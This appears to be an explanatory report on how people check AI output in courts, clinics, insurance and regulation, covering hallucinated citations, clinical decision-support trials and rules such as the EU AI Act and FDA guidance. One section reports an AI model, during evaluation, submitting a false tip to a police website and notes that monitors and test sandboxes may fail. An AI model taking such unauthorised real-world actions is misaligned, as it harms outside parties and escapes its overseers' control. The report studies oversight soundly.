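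Most of the decisions involve people who represented themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In the United States, they accounted for about 60% of 1,058 cases in June 2026, and lawyers accounted for the rest. In a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% of entries involve self-represented people, 18% involve lawyers or law firms, and the remaining 18% are mixed or unclear. The British collection also includes suspected and disputed cases.

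Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. Half of them were lawyers working alone. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the cases. ChatGPT was involved in about half of those, but six involved a Westlaw product and three a Lexis product.

We can't tell from these shares which group makes the most errors per filing, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. Large firms may make fewer mistakes, or they may have more staff to catch mistakes before a brief leaves the firm.

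### Why the count is not an error rate

Charlotin's database can't be used to calculate an error rate because it doesn't show how many AI-assisted filings there are in total or how many contain errors, noticed or not. A case enters the database only if someone notices the error, a judge writes about it and Charlotin learns of the decision.

The counts differ even for errors that judges did write about. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases, Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions, and Westlaw had put its own on 797, according to UNC Law Library.

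The total number of AI-assisted filings is even harder to establish. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara County complaints that researchers examined, up from almost none in 2022. But one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their estimate with filings from Charlotin's database, where AI use was clear, and filings written before ChatGPT. Their method therefore counts filings that resemble known failures and could miss AI text that a careful lawyer has rewritten.

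Another approach is to check the citations in all filings, whether people or language models wrote them. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park did this for millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective each year, including the years before ChatGPT.

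That result is compatible with thousands of hallucinated citations. If 60,000 of every million citations are defective because of human error, 1,000 invented cases would raise the share only from 6.0% to 6.1%. Sobel and colleagues also found it very hard to distinguish hallucinations from human mistakes at this scale, because a citation with a mistyped volume number and a citation to an invented case can both match no real case. The 6% is not a rate of serious errors, because a reader can often find the right case despite a small mistake in the citation.

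The trend is uncertain too. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Charlotin has since logged fewer cases each quarter: 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

These quarterly counts may still rise. Adding them to the 712 decisions known at the end of 2025 gives 2,102, which is 232 fewer than the November total, most likely because Charlotin keeps finding older decisions. The decline may also have occurred because judges are less inclined to write about an error that no longer surprises them, or because lawyers are more careful. But Garner, a columnist for the *ABA Journal*, points out that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations.

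Better models are a plausible explanation for 2026, but progress before then was uneven. In the test mentioned earlier, from *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight generations of ChatGPT for documents similar to those that had got people into trouble. The share of citations that were invented, or that paired a case name with another case's reference, fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so each document took longer to check.

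### A brief written with a legal research tool

ChatGPT can invent cases when it works from memory, but lawyers also get into trouble with tools that search real law. The Sixth Circuit described one such failure in *United States v. Farris* (2026). John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case and was appealing his sentence, which the trial court had lengthened because of his leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload documents from the case to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which drafted the main brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. He prepared the reply brief the same way.

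The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources and two cases that the brief misdescribed.

| What the brief said | What the court found | What could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| The official commentary on the sentencing guidelines contains a sentence about "mere presence" | The commentary contains no such sentence | A text search |
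| In *Washington*, the Sixth Circuit reversed a longer sentence on similar facts, with a quotation | The court had upheld the longer sentence, and the quotation was false | A text search for the quotation, and a reader for the outcome |
| In *Anthony*, the court removed a longer sentence because nothing showed that the defendant had directed anyone, with a quotation | The court did so because of how people were counted, the defendant had conceded his role, and the quotation was false | A text search for the quotation, and a reader for the reason |

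All the sources in this brief were real, so a check that only confirmed they exist would have passed it. Ordinary software could have searched each source for the quoted words, an exact check that takes almost no time. That search would not have revealed that *Washington* was decided the other way; a lawyer or a model had to read the decision to find that out.

Howe had most of what a reviewer needs. He had practised for 40 years, spent six hours on the draft, could change any sentence and could have opened the cited decisions. He admitted that he had not adequately checked the draft. This fits the definition of automation bias, since he could easily have found the evidence against it. The opinion doesn't describe how he used the six hours, so he may have read the decisions carelessly or never opened them.

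The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred the matter for possible discipline. Farris, who had the most at stake, had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs because of an error he was in no position to catch.

One case can't show how often CoCounsel errs. The opinion also doesn't establish whether the tool failed to retrieve the decisions or retrieved and misread them, as an earlier Westlaw tool often did in tests by Magesh and colleagues. The court caught the errors partly by luck, because renaming a file would have removed the first clue, though its later review of the citations might have exposed them anyway.

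### Automatic citation checking

Current evidence suggests that having software check every court brief would create a lot of work. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs written before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors. That catch rate and its F1 score of 55.0% imply that only about four in ten of its flags were right.

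That share would probably be lower in ordinary briefs, because about a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong. GPT-5 also took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. It caught 83.2% of the statements that misrepresented a case but only 52.8% of wrong page references.

Some of these failures came from missing information. The free sources the software searched did not always include page numbers, and some decisions are easy to find only in commercial databases. People without lawyers, who account for most of the known cases, usually lack access to those databases. Wider public access to court records would solve this, but a better model would not.

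The software also found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models came into use. A court that screened only filings marked as AI-assisted would miss errors like these. Sobel and colleagues argue that courts should treat a bad citation the same way whether a person or a model produced it.

### Models that check clinicians

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a model to catch clinicians' errors, whereas in the court cases a person was supposed to catch the model's. Its AI Consult tool, built on an OpenAI model, reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds, but the clinician still decides what to do.

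Penda and OpenAI compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians then checked a sample of the records for errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so most errors still occurred. The results also depended on an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool.

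Physicians graded the visits from written records. If the tool prompts a clinician to write down a finding she would otherwise have left out, the record improves even if the patient gets the same treatment. The randomised trial in Kenyan clinics that Ranji described supports this concern, because documentation improved but treatment failures did not fall. OpenAI also had an interest in the result of the Penda study, since the tool ran on its model.

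The model in Penda's clinics has a practical advantage over many human reviewers because it checks every visit with the same instructions and doesn't get tired. But it can use only what the clinician has written. If she doesn't notice that a patient is dehydrated, or notices but doesn't record it, the signal may stay green.

### Did specialists simply copy the chatbot?

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot PreA in two busy hospitals in western China. PreA asks patients about their symptoms, suggests diagnoses and tests, and writes a report for the specialist they are about to see. The researchers randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff or see the specialist without it.

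Patients who used PreA alone averaged 3.14 minutes with the specialist, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who did not use it. Specialists rated the coordination of care much higher, and patients found it easier to communicate. Help from staff made no significant difference. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report.

A specialist can read a suggested diagnosis in fifteen seconds but can hardly check it in that time, so Tao and colleagues looked for signs that specialists had adopted PreA's suggestions without thinking. They trained software to tell from the specialists' notes whether a patient had used PreA, and it did little better than chance. The notes for patients who had used PreA and those who hadn't also showed no significant differences in medical history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that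 specialists did not directly adopt the suggestions.

The trial does not clearly show whether specialists copied PreA's conclusions or reached their own. In roughly 25% to 30% of cases, depending on the part of the note, the specialist had written nothing that could be compared with PreA's report. In the rest, the two agreed more than 90% of the time. But a specialist who copied a common diagnosis from PreA would leave the same note as one who reached it independently. Copying would show up mainly when PreA was wrong, and the trial did not examine those cases separately.

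If the notes really did not change, PreA also did not measurably improve the specialists' decisions. Expert raters scored its reports well above the specialists' notes, but that comparison left out cases of disagreement and counted blank notes, both of which favour PreA. The trial's main outcomes were time and people's ratings of the experience, so it supports using PreA to prepare a short consultation but provides little evidence on whether a specialist would catch PreA's mistakes.

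Before the trial, Tao and colleagues gave a copy of the chatbot extra training on 515 recorded local consultations. In simulated cases, this copy failed 30% of the time to offer a diagnosis when one was needed, and it left out questions that guidelines recommend. It had learned the clinicians' shortcuts along with their knowledge, and a monitor built from past decisions could do the same.

### A tool that doctors stopped opening

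A check can also fail because nobody uses it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. Doctors in one unit could consult it, while a parallel unit worked as usual. Together, the two units saw 1,138 patients.

Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. With one failure in 100, the true share of inappropriate outputs could be as high as 4.7%. The average patient stay was 4.9 hours in both units.

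Over the four weeks, doctors' use of SHAKED fell from 68% of opportunities to 30%. Each additional hour of a shift also reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%, so a doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 12% chance six hours later.

Yesil attributes the decline within shifts to fatigue, which is plausible, but hours worked don't measure fatigue directly. Later hours may also have been busier or brought different patients, and the fall over four weeks may have happened because the novelty wore off. The cause matters to a hospital because shorter shifts would help tired doctors but not those who had found the tool slow or unhelpful.

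A check catches fewer errors when doctors rarely use it. If a tool flags 90% of errors but doctors open it for only 30% of patients, it flags at most 27% of errors, assuming that errors are equally common among the other patients. Doctors may do better if they know when they need help. In the trial, the odds of doctors using SHAKED were about three times as high when a case involved a radiology consultation. But a doctor who is confidently wrong has no reason to open SHAKED, whereas Penda's tool runs in the background and interrupts the doctor.

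### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting software make some decisions alone. In January 2026, the state's Department of Commerce announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic, a health AI company, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs taken for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. After that, the software can renew drugs in that class without prior approval.

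Starting with full review is sensible, but 250 cases can rule out only fairly common errors. If physicians found no errors in those cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, or 120 errors in 10,000 renewals. A dangerous drug combination that occurs in one in 2,000 patients would probably not appear among the first 250.

Physicians may also miss some errors. A prescription renewal looks routine because a doctor has already chosen the drug and dose, so the main danger is that something has changed since then. Declining kidney function, for example, may cause no symptoms that a patient would mention to a chatbot. A physician who reviews only the patient's answers and prescription history would also miss the decline, and her approval would then count as evidence that the software was right. Periodic blood tests would show the decline in patients taking drugs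 whose safe dose depends on kidney function.

### Medicare's review of denied treatments

When an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, the patient may go without it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, now uses AI in six states to review some requests for coverage before treatment. The pilot, WISeR, covers 15 treatments that the government considers prone to overuse or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor uploads the reasons for a treatment, and software from a private company assesses them.

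The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, says doctors should get an answer within 72 hours. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) reports that a human clinician at the company must review any denial by the AI. Approvals need no such review. Reviewing denials protects patients from wrongful ones, which are more harmful than wrongful approvals, as long as the clinician has the time and records to judge the case.

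Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful spinal condition, was denied an injection three times, although his doctors sent more documentation. After the third denial, he learned that AI had been involved, and was outraged that apparently no person had handled the request. The Washington State Medical Association says some patients have waited four weeks or more. Doctors also report that some of the companies issuing denials are hard to reach or struggle to explain their decisions.

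Magnuson's account does not prove that the company skipped the human review. A clinician may have read his file and agreed with the AI, or may have approved the denial without reading it, and a patient cannot tell which happened. To find out, outsiders would need to know how long clinicians spend on each case, how often they reverse the AI and how many of the denials they confirm are later overturned. A low reversal rate alone would not show that clinicians approve denials without reading the files, since the AI might be accurate.

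Another concern is that the clinician who reviews a denial works for a company that can earn money if the denial stands. When CMS announced the pilot in 2025, it planned to pay the companies a share of the spending they prevented. Mitchell and colleagues advise against having people review work that they would profit from approving. A clinician employed by someone else would avoid this conflict.

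It is unclear whether the companies use language models, older kinds of machine learning or a mixture. Jeffrey Marr, a health economist at Brown University, calls the systems "a complete black box" and says outsiders can learn very little about what information they use. The pilot therefore provides useful evidence about human review of automated denials, but not about language models in particular.

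### A false tip found after two months

Some errors reach the outside world before anyone knows a decision was made. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders while Anthropic was evaluating it. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites. According to Fortune (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

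The receiving site marked the tip as spam, which appears to have limited the harm. Anthropic found the tip in a later investigation but could not take it back. A monitor can prevent such an action only if it finishes checking the request before the software sends anything. Reading records afterwards can still reveal a pattern and allow the developer to warn the people affected, but in two months detectives could waste a lot of time on a false lead.

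Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal overall impact and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension prevents a model from contacting a real website even if every monitor misses the attempt. Evaluations will have to use copies of websites, which are safer but may be easier for a model to recognise as a test.

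## What laws and professional rules ask of those who deploy a model

Most rules on high-stakes AI require that a qualified reviewer be able to check the output, but none of the rules described here sets a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. Some specify what the reviewer must see or personally decide, while others require little more than that someone hold the role.

### The EU AI Act

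The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, as well as AI in many medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. In the drug X example, the clinic is the deployer.

According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

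- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- halt the system safely, for instance with a stop button.

These abilities make good review possible but don't guarantee it. A pharmacist could have all of them and still approve a dose based on a miscopied creatinine value. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard. The physicians in the first ChatGPT trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of AI training, and those who received planted errors still did worse. The Act also requires providers to declare how accurate a system is, but a clinic can't learn from that figure how many of the system's errors its staff will catch.

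Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The second reviewer helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes, which seems likely if both have already seen the system's match.

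The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's own duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

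The "support" that Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires could include enough time to check each case, but the article doesn't specify how much. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show who holds the role, but not whether that person has time for it or ever changes a decision. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains how to carry out or enforce the oversight requirement.

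Companies cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system is high-risk.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A dosing assistant that counts as a medical device would normally fall into the second group. The duty to report serious incidents will start on the same dates, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

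Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. How many systems stay exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, since developers release new models every few months.

The same regulation weakened a duty that already applies. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not "guarantee any specific level" of it. The Commission also no longer has to set a binding template for providers' plans to monitor systems after release. It must instead publish guidance by September 2027, and providers must still monitor their systems, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

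### Decisions without meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A language model's recommendation might therefore count as the decision if the person who signs off on it nearly always follows the recommendation.

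Authorities can impose large fines for breaches. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber. The Commission has proposed rewriting the article to say when automated decisions are allowed. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an opinion from the EU's data-protection bodies favoured keeping the prohibition in principle. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the Commission's change.

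The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026. The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026), draft guidance from the British data-protection regulator, explains what makes involvement meaningful. The reviewer should:

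- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, before the organisation applies it to anyone, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Typing in the data or designing the system doesn't count as human involvement.

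These tests require the reviewer to do real work, not just sign off, but they don't require the reviewer to be good at finding errors. The doctors who listened to heart sounds examined every case and could change every answer, yet on balance they replaced their own right answers with the AI's wrong ones.

The British approach also affects clinics that choose which cases a person sees. In the earlier example, the pharmacist reviewed the 3,000 riskiest doses out of 10,000. Under the draft guidance, the other 7,000 would be solely automated decisions, and probably significant ones because they concern treatment. They would also use health data, for which the law sets stricter conditions, such as the patient's explicit consent. If the clinic instead sent all 10,000 doses to the same pharmacist without giving her more hours, she would have 30% as much time for each. She might catch fewer errors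 even though she reviewed every dose.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In mid-November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### The FDA and software that advises clinicians

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review the basis for a recommendation can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. The law exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as a laboratory result, and support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. It must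 also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, and how the developer built and tested it. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. The dosing assistant could do this by showing the creatinine result, its date and the sentence it relied on from the drug label. The FDA's guidance comes closer than anything in Article 14 to describing what a pharmacist needs to catch a wrong dose. The model's own explanation of its answer would be a poor substitute for these details, because it may leave out what influenced the answer.

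Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not settled when a decision counts as time-critical, though the agency's examples help a little. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can avoid FDA enforcement, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours cannot.

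The FDA bases this treatment of urgent decisions on automation bias, which it says increases when there is no time to consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) objects that the agency cites only one source for this concern, from 2004. More recent trials show that wrong advice can mislead doctors, but they don't settle how much of the effect is automation bias or whether urgency makes it worse.

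Software that gives a specific treatment instruction, such as a single recommended dose, normally fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy could cover the dosing assistant, since the label allows only half the dose at a clearance of 25. The FDA's examples of exempt software include software whose recommendations follow the current version of a drug's approved label, so an assistant that used the old label for drug X would not match.

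The guidance is not binding, and it says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". A company could therefore conclude that its software is exempt without measuring whether clinicians notice wrong recommendations. If clinicians don't notice them, the exemption replaces FDA oversight with a human check that doesn't work. The EU's draft guidelines avoid this problem because a system stays high-risk whether or not anyone reviews it.

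### Health insurers and federal agencies

Several American states regulate how health insurers use AI to refuse coverage. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The software may not rely only on data about groups of patients. Insurers must periodically review its performance and outcomes, and the state can inspect the software.

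In 2025, Texas barred automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part. Arizona requires a medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent judgement.

California's law includes some measurement of the software, but an insurer could review its AI's accuracy every year without learning how often its physicians confirm a wrongful denial. Regulators would need data on the reviewers, which outsiders also lack for Medicare's WISeR pilot. Appeals alone wouldn't show every wrongful denial, because many patients never file one. State insurance laws generally don't govern Medicare, so they offer little protection to patients in the pilot.

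The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for US federal agencies using "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test a system under conditions that reflect its expected use, assess its impact, monitor it, train and assess its operators, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that cannot see inside a vendor's model must test it in other ways, such as by querying it and examining the answers.

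Of the rules described here, this memorandum requires the most measurement. The operator assessments it requires could include testing whether operators catch errors, but each agency chooses the method and the passing standard. Agencies' chief AI officers can also waive individual practices in some circumstances.

### Who answers for a citation

Courts have mostly made whoever signs a document responsible for checking it. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida amended the state's rules (*In re*, SC2026-0673) so that anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June and applies to lawyers and to people who represent themselves. If a filing breaks the rule, the court may impose sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to respond.

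The court also ended differing local requirements to disclose AI use and certify accuracy, though Florida's courts can still warn people about AI. This makes filers responsible for their citations whether or not they used AI, which makes sense because people also cite cases wrongly without it. But judges lose a clue about which filings to check more closely.

The Florida rule requires citations to be correct but does not prescribe how to check them. Signers promise only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief" that there are good grounds for a document, but the new promise about citations has no such qualification. Under a literal reading, even a careful signer breaks the rule if one citation is wrong, though the court can choose not to impose a sanction. Federal courts instead require an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances.

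The meaning of "accurately cited" is less clear. A false quotation like those in *Farris* would presumably break the rule. But if a brief gives a real case's name and reference correctly but misstates what the court decided, someone might argue that the citation itself is accurate.

Nobody measures how well the rule works, and enforcing it depends on a judge, a clerk or the opposing side noticing an error. UNC Law Library sees the Florida court's decision to step in as a sign of how much work checking citations creates for court staff. The threat of sanctions may make signers more careful, but it doesn't give people without a lawyer access to the commercial databases that make checking easier.

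In its advisory Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association says that how much independent verification a lawyer needs depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not have to read every remaining contract. But a small sample can rule out only common errors. If a lawyer finds no mistakes in 30 summaries, up to about one in ten of the others could still be wrong.

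### A common sequence for deployment

Together, these rules and the deployments described earlier suggest a sequence of steps, some with better support than others.

| Step | Where it appears | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the intended use | AI Act, FDA guidance | Mostly judgement |
| Test on local cases before release | Federal agency rules, in part | Experiments |
| Review every case at first, then relax on evidence | Utah's Doctronic pilot; bar guidance, in part | Arithmetic |
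| Keep logs | AI Act, ICO draft guidance | Judgement |
| Monitor for drift, meaning changes in performance over time | AI Act, federal agency rules, California's insurance law | Experiments, indirectly |
| Report incidents | AI Act | Judgement |
| Keep a way to stop | AI Act, federal agency rules | Judgement and one experiment |

Testing on local cases has the best support, because results from elsewhere often don't carry over. Fiedler's judge model was much better at marking one model's answers than another's, and in Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, how often both checkers missed the same error varied widely from pair to pair. These experiments give a clinic good reason not to rely on a vendor's figures, though they don't prove that clinics which test locally harm fewer patients. A clinic has to define the intended use before testing, or it won't know which cases to include.

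Reviewing every case at first is sensible, but no experiment described here compares it with other ways of starting. Its value depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they catch every error, the clinic needs about 300 clean cases to claim a failure rate below 1%. If they catch only 70%, it needs about 430. The clinic can estimate the catch rate by planting wrong doses during this period, as long as someone removes them before they reach a patient, but the estimate may be too high. None of the rules described here explicitly requires deployers to plant errors.

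The clinic can then relax review in stages, starting with the doses least likely to cause harm, and keep checking a random sample of the rest. In the United Kingdom, it would first need a legal basis for leaving doses unreviewed.

Logs let a clinic find every patient who received a dose based on an outdated label, though they don't prevent errors by themselves. To make this possible, they must record the label version and creatinine value the assistant used, and what the reviewer saw and changed. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short for rare errors. If a clinic makes 500 dosing decisions a month and 0.2% of them are wrong, six months of logs would contain about six errors, too few to tell whether a new version of the model had made one kind of error more common.

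The argument for monitoring drift rests mainly on the heart-sound experiment, in which few participants noticed that the AI was getting worse. The experiment didn't test whether a hospital comparing many cases would be better at noticing this.

Incident reports should help because many organisations use the same models, so a fault that one clinic finds may be harming patients at others. But like the database of fake citations, the reports can show what goes wrong but can't show how often it happens.

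A way to stop the model is useful only if someone or something uses it. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of enforced rejections with ones that were only recorded supports automatic blocking, but it doesn't show that a busy pharmacist would press a stop button in time. If the clinic switches the dosing assistant off, patients will still need their drugs, so the clinic must also have enough staff who can calculate doses themselves.
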